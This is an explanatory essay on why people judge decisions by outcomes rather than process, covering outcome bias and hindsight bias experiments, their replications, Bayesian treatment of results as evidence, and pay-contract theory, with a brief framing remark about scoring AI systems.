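# Why people attend to results more than to the process behind them, and what this means for judging AI systems

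## Process, product and outcome

People can judge a decision by how it was reached or by what came of it. The same choice arises with an argument, where they can check whether the steps are sound or whether the conclusion is true, and with a plan or a student's exam paper. Since the 1970s, psychologists have collected evidence that people attend more to results than to the reasoning and steps behind them. This now matters in practice too, because developers often score AI systems on the final answer or the finished task. Whether it is a mistake to focus on results depends on the case, and the question is hard to discuss without distinguishing between process, product and outcome.

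A *process* is the reasoning, methods and steps by which a person or system reaches a conclusion or pursues a goal. The *product* is what the process delivers directly, such as a belief, an answer, a decision or a piece of work. The *outcome* is what then happens in the world, which may also depend on chance.

A man who has had too many drinks at a bar decides to drive home. The process is how he reaches that decision. He feels fine, the road is short, and he doesn't think of taking a taxi. The product is the decision to drive, and the outcome is that he gets home safely. Spetzler, Winter and Meyer (2024) use this driver in *Closing the Decision Quality Gap* to argue that a safe arrival doesn't make driving a good decision. Likewise, a sober driver who keeps to the speed limit and enters a junction on a green light may be hit by a car running the red, even though her decision to drive home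 was fine. Annie Duke, a former professional poker player, says in *Making Better Decisions by Thinking in Bets with Annie Duke*, an interview for How to Be Awesome at Your Job, that people run red lights and get through safely, and that people have accidents on green ones. She adds that everybody more or less knows this in the abstract.

In both stories, the product and the outcome differ in quality because of chance. The process and the product can also differ in quality, even without any luck on the road. Suppose a pupil who has to simplify 16/64 strikes out the two sixes and writes 1/4. Her answer is correct, but her method is invalid and would wrongly simplify 26/63 to 2/3.

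Herbert Simon, who worked in both economics and psychology, distinguished two kinds of rationality in *From substantive to procedural rationality*. Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits the given goals under the given conditions, and procedurally rational when it comes from appropriate deliberation. His example is the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional limits. Once the prices and limits are fixed, there is one right answer. Substantive rationality concerns whether the shopper bought that diet, while procedural rationality concerns how the shopper went about finding it.

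A good procedure must also be one the decision maker can carry out. Simon (1978), in *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought*, defined procedural rationality as the effectiveness of the procedures used to choose, given human powers and limits. The travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, shows why he added that condition. Listing every route would find the best one, but with only twenty cities there are about 60 million billion routes. The salesman therefore needs a method that finds a good route in the time he has.

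### The four combinations

If a process can be good or bad and an outcome can be good or bad, there are four possibilities. Mauboussin (2007), in *More Than You Know*, a book on investing, reproduces a two-by-two matrix by Jay Russo and Paul Schoemaker that gives each a name. The two drivers fill it in:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Good process** | Deserved success: the sober driver gets home | Bad break: another car hits the sober driver |
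| **Bad process** | Dumb luck: the drunk driver gets home | Poetic justice: the drunk driver crashes |

(The last label fits badly if he crashes into somebody else.)

*Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), a column in the American Statistical Association's magazine, Amstat News, says that people tend to judge decisions by their outcomes, while decision analysts think they should judge them by the process. It calls dumb luck, a good outcome from a bad process, the most damaging combination, because the reward arrives before anyone notices that the process was flawed. Mauboussin recounts an example from Paul DePodesta, a former baseball executive. A blackjack player with seventeen asks for another card. The dealer checks that he means it, then deals a four, which makes twenty-one. "Nice hit," says the dealer. Unless the player held an ace, nine of the thirteen card ranks would have put him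 over the limit and lost him the hand.

Dumb luck matters more when it encourages people to repeat the risk. A drunk driver who gets home sees each safe trip as some reason to do it again, even though driving drunk is a terrible policy. *The Safety Illusion*, a set of slides on repeated risks, argues that people usually weigh the risk of a single action when what will hurt them is the pattern of actions over time. If the chance of a crash on one such trip is p, and the trips are independent, the chance of at least one crash in n trips is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a made-up risk of one in a thousand per trip, the chance of at least one crash in 500 trips is about 39%.

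It isn't always clear which row a real case belongs in. A column in Amstat News describes a hard case from the management of duck hunting in the United States, where a statistical model recommended how liberal each season should be. In a dry year, with few ponds and few ducks, the model recommended another liberal season, partly because a heavy harvest in a poor year would provide a lot of information. The technical team followed the recommendation so that regulators and hunters would stay committed to the scheme. The team later learned that none of the regulatory teams had used the full season they were allowed. The column leaves open whether this was deserved success or dumb luck. That is reasonable, because the answer depends on whether the team should have understood the model's recommendation better before deferring to it, which can't be judged from the state of the ducks afterwards.

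### Decision quality

*Decision quality* is how good a decision was given what the decision maker knew and could have found out at the time. The definition includes what they could have found out because otherwise failing to look for information would excuse a bad decision. But there is always more to look up, so the search needs a limit. Spetzler and colleagues, who promote their own decision procedure for companies, set it at the point where further effort is no longer worth the time or expense.

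Decision analysts usually judge a choice by its expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's worth multiplied by its probability. This is different from how often the choice turns out well. Mauboussin imagines a stock with a 75% chance of rising 1% and a 25% chance of falling 10%. The expected result is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 10, a loss of 1.75%, so buying the stock is a bad choice even though it makes money three times out of four. Conversely, if an investor buys ten options at $1 each, and nine expire worthless while one pays $25, the investor loses money on most of the options but makes $15 overall.

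Popular statements of the idea often get this wrong. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that draws on the experience of transportation leaders, uses poker as its model and says the correct decision is the one with the highest probability of winning, even if that is only 51%. That is true when a win and a loss are the same size, but it can fail when they differ, as Mauboussin's stock example shows.

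Expected value ranks only the options that somebody has already thought of, and a decision can go wrong before that point, so practitioners use longer lists of criteria. Spetzler and colleagues list six requirements: a suitable frame for the problem, creative alternatives, clear values, reliable information, sound reasoning and commitment to act. They treat a decision as no better than the weakest of these, so brilliant analysis of the wrong problem does little to improve it. The National Academies guide lists four criteria: a good decision fits the facts, fits the values of the person or organisation, is practical, and can change when new information arrives.

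The lists overlap but differ. Not everyone would count commitment to act, or acceptability to political leaders (which the National Academies include under practicality), as part of good thinking. Keren and de Bruin (2003) concede in *On the Assessment of Decision Quality* that it is often not obvious what a good decision is. They are right, and this makes judging by process harder than it sounds. Mauboussin grants that results are usually easier to assess and more objective.

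*Beyond expected utility* (1994) argues that psychologists should identify the decision processes that tend to lead to desirable outcomes, and use those processes as the standard for judging quality. On this view, results justify a process only over many cases, not in any single one. The Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* puts the idea in everyday terms, saying that consistently better decisions lead on average to consistently better outcomes. If they did not, it would be hard to say why anyone should care about the process, apart from duties such as fairness, which people may owe each other whatever the results.

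Most of this literature passes over an ambiguity in the term "good decision", which can refer to the choice or to the reasoning behind it. Suppose the man at the bar leaves his car behind because his horoscope warned against travel. His decision is good as a product, because staying off the road was the right choice given what he knew, but bad as a piece of reasoning, because his reasons were worthless. The two-by-two matrix has a single row for good choices and good reasoning. That does little harm when the two go together, but it makes the matrix a poor guide to cases like the horoscope or the pupil with her sixes.

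### Three kinds of neglect

The research on neglect of process comes in three separate lines, and the drunk driver's evening has room for all of them.

The next morning his friends hear that he got home safely, and they think no worse of him. If he had hit a lamp post, they would have called him an idiot. They are judging another person's decision by its result.

Then somebody asks him why he thought he was fit to drive. He says that he had eaten and the road was empty. But he may have come up with those reasons afterwards, and the price of a taxi may have been what swayed him at the time. He knows what he concluded but does not reliably know the thinking that led him to it.

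When he picked up the keys, he was picturing the goal, his bed, and not the steps towards it, such as the roundabout and the unlit stretch after it.

In each of these cases, people neglect the process for a different reason. The friends may know exactly how much he drank and give it too little weight. The man explaining himself lacks the information, and weighing things more carefully will not supply it. The man with the keys in his hand cannot inspect the steps yet because he has not worked them out. A judge who had trained herself to disregard outcomes completely might still be as bad as anyone at explaining how she reached her own verdicts, and very bad at planning a new kitchen. So an experiment in which people rate other people's decisions is evidence about such ratings, but not about self-knowledge or planning, and studies of those two are not evidence about the ratings. The three habits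 may have a common cause, since results are generally easier to see than steps, but showing this would take separate evidence, such as a finding that people who show one habit strongly tend to show the others.

### When inattention to process is an error

Ignoring process is often fine. A diner can judge soup without watching the cook make it. Ignoring process is a mistake when knowing about it would have changed the person's answer to the question they were asking, and they already had that knowledge or could have got it with reasonable effort.

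Whether the outcome is the right thing to judge therefore depends on the question. The National Academies guide mentions a company that judges its hiring decisions by whether the new employee performs well. Performance is the right measure if the company wants to know whether to keep this employee. But one good employee is very little evidence about whether it should go on hiring people after a chat over lunch. How much to blame someone is another question. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, accept that it can make sense to punish people more for worse consequences, because it is usually hard to establish what they knew, and because a simple rule may set a clearer precedent for others. A court can fine a drunk driver more heavily for hitting someone without thinking that his decision was any worse than that of a drunk driver who hit no one.

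The test gives a different result for the other two habits. People who don't know how they arrived at a belief make a mistake only if they confidently name the wrong cause. Leaving the steps out of a plan is a mistake only if it makes the plan, or the forecast based on it, worse.

Baron and Hershey made the test precise for judgments of other people's decisions by sorting information by who has it. Actor information is known only to the decision maker when deciding, judge information is known only to the evaluator when evaluating, and joint information is known to both. The judge may also be the actor, looking back. When a friend judges the drunk driver, the number of drinks may be actor information, the length of the road is joint information, and how the drive ended is judge information, since nobody knew it when the driver picked up the keys.

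If the friend does not know about the drinks, a crash is some evidence that he had drunk a lot, so she may fairly think less of his decision. Here the outcome is a clue to actor information.

Now suppose that she sat next to him all evening. She counted the glasses, she knows the road, and she knows everything relevant that he knew. There is no actor information left for the outcome to be a clue to. What remains is the decision itself, and its quality depends on the probabilities as they stood at the time and on how good or bad each possible outcome would be. In symbols, the expected value of a choice a, given the information I, is

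EV(a | I) = Σ p(o | a, I) × u(o)

where the sum runs over every outcome o that might follow, p is its probability and u its worth. Safe arrival is in that sum, and so is the crash, each with its weight. Which of them later happened is nowhere in it. Learning that he got home changes neither the probabilities he faced nor, as Baron and Hershey note, anything about what he valued. They add that the outcome could not have helped him to decide better unless he was clairvoyant.

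Amstat News compares a forecaster with an analyst who studies the same data later. The forecaster works week by week and has only the data up to the present. The analyst can draw a smooth curve through the whole series, and that curve will start bending towards a sudden jump before the jump happens. Marking the forecaster down for missing the jump means grading her against data that did not exist when she made the forecast.

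Outcomes can reveal flaws in a decision. Suppose the sober driver skids on a bend, and it turns out that her tyres were bald. She didn't know, but she could have looked, and decision quality includes what a person could have found out. Her failure to check counts against her, but it counts equally against every driver who sets off without checking and arrives safely. Baron and Hershey make the same point about the general complaint that the decision maker should have gathered more information. The complaint is just as true after a good outcome as after a bad one, and the bad outcome only makes it easier to notice.

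A judge who knows everything relevant that the actor knew should rate the decision the same however it turned out. Outcome bias is letting the outcome change that rating. To demonstrate the bias, an experimenter must first give the judge all the relevant information, because a judge who has to guess what the actor knew may have good reason to think less of a decision that ended badly.

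## Outcome bias: rating the same decision by how it turned out

Baron and Hershey gave participants all the relevant information by describing each decision as a gamble with stated odds. A participant who read that an operation kills 8% of patients knew as much about the risk as the physician in the story.

### The bypass operation

The best-known case concerns a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. Chest pain has forced him to give up work he enjoyed, and it limits his travel and recreation. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in the other.

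Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated this decision and others like it in fifteen cases. The scale ran from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable), with 0 for a decision no better or worse than its opposite. Baron and Hershey reminded the students to rate the decision itself and the quality of the thinking behind it. Fourteen of the cases formed seven pairs, and the two cases in each pair differed only in their outcome. Every student saw both cases in each pair, placed as far apart as the list allowed.

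The physician's decision to operate on the heart received an average rating of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across the seven pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a good outcome. The gap was more than a point when a physician chose between two equally good diagnostic tests, but there was no gap when a physician ordered a useless test for a foot infection. Students rated the decision the same in 46% of the pairs, higher after the success in 44%, and higher after the failure in 9%. Many students said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

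A participant might suspect that the physician knew something the story left out, or hold professionals responsible for whatever happens to their patients. For this reason, the patient made the decision himself in some of the pairs. The gap persisted in those pairs, though it was smaller, at 0.48.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count in such ratings. Seven said no, although they had rated decisions higher when they turned out well, and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but each of them showed a bias of 0.29 to 1.43 points. Four people are too few to generalize from, but if the result holds more widely, asking people whether outcomes affected their judgment can't rule out outcome bias.

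### Gambles and forgone winnings

Real medical decisions are rarely as clear-cut as these, and participants may have filled in details of their own. The third experiment therefore used money. A man receives a letter inviting him to visit Quiet Pond Cottages, where he has been thinking of buying property. For visiting, he can have either $200 or an 80% chance of $300. He must choose by post in advance, and he will learn the gamble's result either way. The forty participants could assume that a fair roulette wheel decided the gamble and that the man knew no more than they did. The gamble is worth $240 on average, though a cautious person could reasonably take the $200.

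The scale now ran from −30 to 30. The man's decision to gamble received an average rating of 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Across four gambles of this kind, winning raised ratings by about 10 points.

The results are stranger when he takes the $200, because he goes home with the same money whatever the gamble would have paid. Participants still rated his choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing, and at only 9.3 if it would have paid $300. Across the four gambles, they rated his choice about 5 points higher when the option he turned down would have had a bad result. Investors may recognise this, since many follow the price of a share they decided not to buy.

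In another version, however, participants' preference for caution outweighed the outcome. The man chooses between a sure $100 and a 50% chance of $200, which have the same expected value. Participants rated taking the sure $100 at 12.4 even when he would have won the $200, and gambling at only 3.0 even when he won.

### Whether "bad decision" just means "bad result"

People often call a decision bad when they mean only that it turned out badly. If participants understood the question that way, they were rating the outcome and made no mistake about the quality of anyone's thinking. Baron and Hershey designed their fourth experiment to address this serious objection.

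They went back to surgery and medical tests, and ruled out some remaining justifications for using the outcome. The physician who decides doesn't perform the operation, has no say in who does, and knows nothing relevant that the participant doesn't. Participants also gave a second rating, predicting from 0 to 100 how competent the physician would be as a decision maker in future, as if patients were going to use the prediction to choose a doctor. A bad outcome is not a sensible basis for that prediction. Participants also said whether they thought the outcome should count, and the analysis of each rating included only those who said it should not.

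The bias persisted in both ratings, but it was small. A good outcome raised the rating of the decision by 2.9 points on the 60-point scale and predicted competence by 3.4 points. In 62% of the pairs, participants predicted exactly the same competence after a success and after a failure.

The main question in the fifth experiment did not use the word "decision". Each of 111 students in a class Baron taught on thinking and decision-making imagined that another student was choosing gambles for both of them, with $20 each at stake. They then said how much they would have to be paid, or would themselves pay, to let that student keep choosing. This time nobody saw two versions of the same story.

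The other student draws from two decks of cards, and red wins. One deck has 26 red cards and 26 black, and the other has an unknown mix. In one condition the student draws from the unknown deck first, puts the card back, and then switches to the ordinary deck. Switching is a mistake if the first card was red, because a red card is some reason to think that the unknown deck has more red cards than black. Switching is right if the first card was black, so a student who loses the first draw makes a better choice by switching than one who wins it.

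Of the 29 participants who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let her choose for them and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, 3 became more willing and 12 less. The other half didn't change their minds. The money was imaginary, which is a weakness, but a loose use of the word "bad" doesn't easily explain a change in whether people want somebody to choose for them. That objection may still explain part of the effect in the other experiments.

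### A larger replication

Twenty students is a small sample for a finding from an article with well over 1,000 citations. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Each participant read one of four versions, in which either the physician or the patient decided and the operation either succeeded or failed. Before rating anything, participants had to answer questions about the story correctly, including one about the 8% risk.

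The physician's decision received an average rating of 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. The patient's decision received 1.76 and 0.90. Psychologists often express such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. Here d was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient. The same two comparisons in 1988 gave 0.53 and 0.21.

The change of design probably explains some of the increase. In 1988 each student read both endings (a within-participants design). Anyone who notices that the two stories differ only in their endings can guess what the researchers are testing and repeat their earlier rating, which brings the two ratings closer together. In a between-participants design, someone who reads only about the failed operation has no earlier rating to match. Everyday judgments are usually like this too, since people rarely see the same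 decision turn out both ways.

A Brazilian study supports this explanation. In *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* (Kakinohana and Pilati, 2023), 409 people each rated one decision with a good outcome and one with a bad outcome. A mayor made one decision and an investor made the other, so participants saw both kinds of outcome but had no earlier answer to copy. Ratings for the good and bad outcomes differed by 1.75 points on a seven-point scale (d = 0.73).

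Some of the growth may have other causes. Aiyer and colleagues used a single story, which may produce an unusually strong effect, and d is not quite comparable between the two designs. The original estimates were also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the physician from 0.06 to 0.99. The formula for d can't explain all of the growth, because the gap in scale points also grew, from 0.90 to 1.36 for the physician and from 0.25 to 0.86 for the patient.

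Neither study included a group who read about the decision without an outcome, so it is unclear whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. Ratings varied more after a failure (standard deviation about 1.5) than after a success (about 0.8), which suggests that failure divides people more.

The replication differs from the original in a way that matters for the objection about "bad decisions". Aiyer and colleagues asked everyone whether the outcome should count, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). The average answer was above 4 in all four versions. Only 44 people answered 1 or 2, and they still showed the bias, with mean ratings of 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure (d = 0.64). The confidence interval for d runs from 0.21 to 1.08, so the true effect could be small.

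Unlike the students of 1988, who seemed to be breaking a rule they accepted, most of the others either had a different rule or took "correct" to mean that the operation worked. The second reading is natural enough, because a patient who dies on the operating table would have done better without the operation, and in that sense operating was incorrect. So the figure from the 44 is better evidence of a mistake than the headline figures are, although it comes from far fewer people.

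### Supervisors who wrote about process

Experience does not seem to remove the bias. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, tested 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners in Rotterdam. Nearly all were general practitioners themselves, and they had been practising for almost twenty years on average. Each read six invented cases in which a trainee settles on one diagnosis and never considers another. In one case, the trainee assumes that a patient who is short of breath has pneumonia, and prescribes antibiotics without testing for a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The patient recovers in one version of the case, while in the other the patient has an embolism and gets worse.

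The supervisors gave the trainees a mean score of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so the first average is a pass and the second is a fail. The trainees' reasoning was the same in both versions, including its flaw, and only the final paragraph differed.

The supervisors also wrote down what the trainee had done well and badly. Two coders split these comments into separate points and classed 97% of the points as about process. The coding was generous, since any remark that didn't refer to the outcome could count, but the supervisors clearly rarely cited the outcome itself. They made more criticisms after a bad outcome, 2.35 per case against 1.80, while the amount of praise hardly changed. They then scored each trainee again, and writing the feedback had made no difference to the scores.

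So people can talk almost entirely about the process, as these supervisors did, while the outcome affects how much fault they find in it. A trainee who read only the comments would see little sign that the patient's recovery had affected the mark. Van Sassen and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier study by Laura Zwaan and others, in which physicians found twice as many errors in an ambiguous case when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong.

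This study kept the text of each case identical, but it did not state the odds as Baron and Hershey did. The supervisors had to judge for themselves how likely an embolism was, and learning that the patient had one may have changed their estimate. If so, part of the one-point gap is due to hindsight bias.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is judging an event to have been more foreseeable after learning that it happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the standard 1975 demonstration, reports that people who learned of an outcome judged it to have been more likely. The essay *Hindsight bias* describes an experiment of this type, in which five groups of students read the same background on an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas. The students gave the chances they would have assigned to each of four endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate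 with or without a peace settlement. The researchers told four of the groups that one of these endings was the real one, a different ending for each group. In such experiments, people tend to give the ending they were told a higher probability than people who were told no ending.

Direct replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. Researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings over the past fifty years, so the failures cast more doubt on the numbers in the first experiments than on whether the bias exists.

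Hindsight bias and outcome bias can both make a surgeon's decision look foolish after a patient dies. A judge with hindsight bias comes to think, wrongly, that the risk was obviously higher than 8%, and she lowers her rating because a higher risk would have made the operation a worse choice. A judge with only outcome bias accepts that the risk was 8% but lowers the rating anyway. Correcting the judge's estimate of the risk would therefore fix the rating only in the first case.

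Baron and Hershey stated the odds to try to block the first route and see whether the outcome still affected ratings through the second. The roulette wheel blocks the first route better than the surgery does, because a participant can privately doubt a hospital's statistics but has little reason to doubt a fair wheel. Outside the laboratory, outcomes can usually affect ratings through both routes, and the two biases can add up.

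Baron and Hershey also discuss an older study, by Mitchell and Kalb, that tried to separate an outcome's direct effect on judged responsibility from its effect through judged probability. Nurses read about poor work by other nurses, such as leaving a bed rail down, after which the patient either fell out of bed or didn't. Readers who learned of a fall judged a fall more probable and the nurse more responsible. But among readers who had learned the same outcome, those who thought a fall more probable did not reliably hold the nurse more responsible. This is weak evidence for a direct effect, because a fall may also be a fair clue to something the nurse could see and the readers couldn't, such as how restless the patient was.

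### Why the outcome moves the rating

Fischhoff found that knowing the outcome also changed which facts people considered relevant. Baron and Hershey suspected that something similar happens when people rate decisions. When a patient dies during surgery, the death draws attention to the risk of dying, which was already an argument against operating. People who then try to weigh the arguments afresh can't easily keep that one from standing out. Of the proposed explanations, only this one, the salience explanation, has been tested directly.

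The test was part of the second experiment, in which 41 people rated surgical decisions and decisions about a cancer test. After rating each decision, they rated the importance of several reasons for and against it, such as the chance that an operation would succeed or the chance that it would kill the patient. Baron and Hershey subtracted the total importance of the reasons against from the total importance of the reasons in favour. If salience affects the ratings, the difference should be higher after a good outcome than after a bad one.

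It was higher when a physician had decided on the surgery, but not reliably higher when the patient had decided or in the cancer cases. Yet outcome bias appeared in all three sets and was similar in size (5.0 points for physicians' surgery, 4.2 for patients' and 3.5 for the cancer test). In the gambles, salience showed up when the man had played but not when he had declined, although the forgone results also affected the ratings. Baron and Hershey could not explain why the surgery results differed between physicians and patients. They concluded that salience is at most part of the cause.

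Even the successes are open to doubt, because participants rated the reasons after they rated the decision and may have been justifying a judgment they had already made on other grounds.

In the cancer cases, participants also misjudged the decision itself. The woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it at once only if the chance is 20% or more. A positive X-ray would raise the chance only to about 17%. Since the X-ray can't change what they do and has costs and dangers, the right decision is to skip it. Participants rated physicians who ordered the X-ray at 11.2 or 16.8, depending on the outcome, and physicians who skipped it at −9.3 or −1.0. Their mistake about the reasoning lowered the better physicians' ratings far more than the outcome did, so removing outcome bias would not have made these participants good judges of process.

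The second proposed cause is a useful rule applied too widely. Bad outcomes often come from bad decisions, so people who usually lack the details learn to judge by results. They may then keep doing so even when they have all the details. Baron and Hershey suggest that people may learn the rule rigidly from seeing others punished for reasonable decisions that went wrong. When asked why outcomes should count, some participants roughly stated the rule. The explanation is plausible and fits a bias that appears in cases involving surgeons, roulette wheels and decks of cards, but none of the five experiments tested it directly.

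Some people also seem to treat luck as a personal trait. One participant wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions." In an experiment by Ellen Langer, people were less willing to sell a lottery ticket when they had picked the number themselves. People who think this way have a reason to let a lucky student keep drawing cards, so the belief would explain the fifth experiment fairly well. The belief is mistaken, because nothing about the winner makes her next card more likely to be red. Baron and Hershey did not test this explanation either.

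Participants may also not believe what the experimenter tells them. A participant may read that the physician knew only the 8% figure and still feel that a competent physician would have foreseen the death. Baron and Hershey count this as a bias too, provided the participant has no good reason for the disbelief. Consistent with such disbelief, Aiyer and colleagues found that people who read about a successful operation were more likely to think that most others would have chosen it, with a mean of 4.04 on a five-point scale against 3.78 after a failure. In an exploratory analysis, this belief accounted for roughly 15% of the outcome bias.

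A general tendency to think carelessly is a less likely cause of outcome bias. Kakinohana and Pilati measured three other biases in the same people, including anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. None of the three correlated with outcome bias. This evidence is limited because each person's score for each bias came from only two answers, and noisy scores can hide a real correlation.

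### Wrongness and punishment

How much the outcome affects people's judgment depends heavily on what they are asked to judge. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) begins with two men who drink beer at the same bar and then lose control of their cars on the same snowy roads. Hal hits a tree, and Peter hits a girl playing in the snow. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine, while Peter faced two and a half to fifteen years in prison. Many people feel that the two men behaved equally wrongly but would not want to give them the same sentence.

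Cushman tested this by varying three facts independently in short stories. In one, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class while her partner holds the metal. The versions differ in whether Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she believes the heat will reach it, and whether the hand gets burned or the partner happens to let go and avoids the burn. Separate groups of online volunteers rated how wrong Jenny's behaviour was, whether it was permissible, how much blame she deserved, or how much punishment she deserved. The table gives the share of the variation in ratings that each fact explained.

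| Question | Her belief | Her desire | The actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Judgments of wrongness depended almost entirely on what Jenny thought and wanted. Judgments of blame and punishment also depended on her thoughts and wants, but the burn affected them about seven times as much as it affected judgments of wrongness.

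In a further experiment, when the partner let go of Jenny's metal in time, they picked up another hot piece and burned themselves on that. Oddly, people blamed Jenny less in this case than when nobody got hurt, even if she had been trying to burn her partner. Cushman explains this by proposing two separate processes of judgment. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an action and consider the mental state behind it. On this account, the burn from the other piece prompts people to look for its cause, and they blame Jenny less because she didn't cause it. When nobody is burned, they don't look for a cause and judge her by her bad intention.

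These results don't show that outcome bias is weak. The 3% is a share of the variation across stories in which Jenny either was or wasn't trying to burn somebody, and almost any other effect would look small next to a difference that large. In the bypass case, only the outcome differed between the two versions. Wrongness also differs from decision quality, since a surgeon can mean well and think badly. But Cushman's results do show that a study of blame or punishment can't replace a study of decision quality. Baron and Hershey had already seen this difficulty in a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, in which people held a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage was worse. "Responsible" might have meant that he deserved a heavier penalty, so Baron and Hershey asked about the quality of thinking instead.

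In Cushman's stories the narrator says what Jenny believed and wanted, but people judging real accidents have to work that out for themselves. The review *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) notes that they may infer what was in somebody's mind from what happened. Because Peter hit a child, his neighbours may decide that he was drunker than Hal or cared less about the danger. They could be wrong, but they weren't at the bar and may have little else to go on.

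## When a result is evidence about a decision, and when it is luck

Peter's neighbours know little about his drive except how it ended, and most people who judge a stranger's decision are in the same position. Patients can't see how a surgeon reaches a decision. Clients rarely read the research behind a recommendation, and might not understand it if they did. When the process is hidden, the outcome is most of the evidence people have, so it would be a mistake to ignore it.

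In the same article that demonstrated outcome bias, Baron and Hershey accepted that an outcome can be evidence about a decision. If the outcome is all a judge has, they wrote, it is reasonable to start from the assumption that a bad outcome came from a bad decision. Their example is a space-shuttle accident, and they point out that people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that went well. Outcomes are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to mislead people about what they knew. An adviser can invent a careful-sounding reason for a recommendation afterwards, but a profit is harder to fake.

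### How much one success is worth

Suppose half of all financial advisers are careful and half are careless. Careful advisers' recommendations succeed 90% of the time, and careless advisers' succeed 70% of the time. A client picks an adviser at random and follows one recommendation, which succeeds. How likely is it that her adviser is careful?

Take 100 advisers of each kind. Ninety of the careful ones succeed and so do seventy of the careless ones, so 90 of the 160 successful advisers are careful, or about 56%. Of the forty who fail, only ten are careful, or 25%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer for the success:

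P(careful | success) = P(success | careful) × P(careful) / P(success) = 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.8 ≈ 0.56

Odds are easier to work with for a series of results. Each success multiplies the odds that the adviser is careful by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.3, or a third. If the results are independent, ten successes in a row multiply the odds by about 12.3, which raises the probability from 50% to about 93%.

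Failures are three times as common among careless advisers, and it takes five successes to outweigh one failure, so a client reasons well if she thinks much less of her adviser after a single failure. She would be wrong to be very impressed by a single success, because careless advisers usually succeed too. People seem prone to this kind of mistake. In experiments reported in *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments* (Hong and Henrich, 2026), people attributed success and failure too much to skill or effort and too little to chance.

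If the client has watched the adviser work and seen that he is careful, she is in the same position as the friend who counted the driver's drinks. She was 100% sure he was careful before the result came in, and under Bayes' rule she should remain 100% sure whether the recommendation succeeds or fails.

Most clients are somewhere in between, and the more they know about the process, the less a result should change their minds. A client who is already 95% sure that her adviser is careful, perhaps because she has read some of his reports, should drop to about 86% after a failure and rise only to about 96% after a success.

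People can also learn about the odds from a result, as they did from the first card from the unknown deck in Baron and Hershey's fifth experiment. A failed recommendation may show that recommendations of that type succeed less often than expected. The adviser then has a reason to choose differently next time, even though his first choice was good given what he knew. This complicates any study of people who change course after a bad result, since they may have learned something about the odds.

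Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, asked when judging by outcomes is justified, and criticised other researchers for not establishing that the judgments they had studied were biased. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that this criticism rested on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing that careful advisers succeed, this adviser succeeded, and so this adviser is careful. The argument can't make its conclusion certain, but a success does make it more probable that the adviser is careful, as long as careful advisers succeed more often than careless ones, so the probabilistic version need not be a fallacy. Lipshitz also argued, more persuasively, that psychologists can study how far people judge by outcomes without first settling whether they are wrong to do so.

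### What an employer should reward

Economists met the same problem in designing pay. An employer often can't see how hard or how well someone works, so she pays by results, which depend partly on luck. Most employees dislike this risk and want higher average pay to accept it. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out when extra information, even if imperfect, would improve a contract based only on the result.

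The answer is that the employer should use the information if it says something about the employee's actions that the result doesn't already say. In symbols, let x be the result, y the further signal and a the employee's action. The signal is useless when the joint probability of x and y can be split into two factors,

f(x, y | a) = g(x, y) × h(x | a)

because the action then appears only in the factor for the result. Once the employer knows x, knowing y as well tells her nothing more about a. In every other case the signal has some value. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (2014) sums up the result as saying that any signal that is informative about the agent's action will be included in the contract. Economists call this the informativeness principle. It holds quite generally, though not under every set of assumptions.

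A signal can pass this test even when the employee has no influence over it. Suppose that good and bad years are equally common. In a good year, 98% of careful advisers and 96% of careless ones succeed. In a bad year, 82% and 44% do. (These average to the earlier 90% and 70%.) The kind of year alone is not evidence of whether an adviser is careful, but it affects how strongly a success suggests that he is. A success raises the probability that he is careful from 50% to only 50.5% in a good year, but to 65% in a bad one. An employer who pays the same bonus for both is paying mostly for luck in the good year. Comparing an adviser with his peers is one way to find out what kind of year it was.

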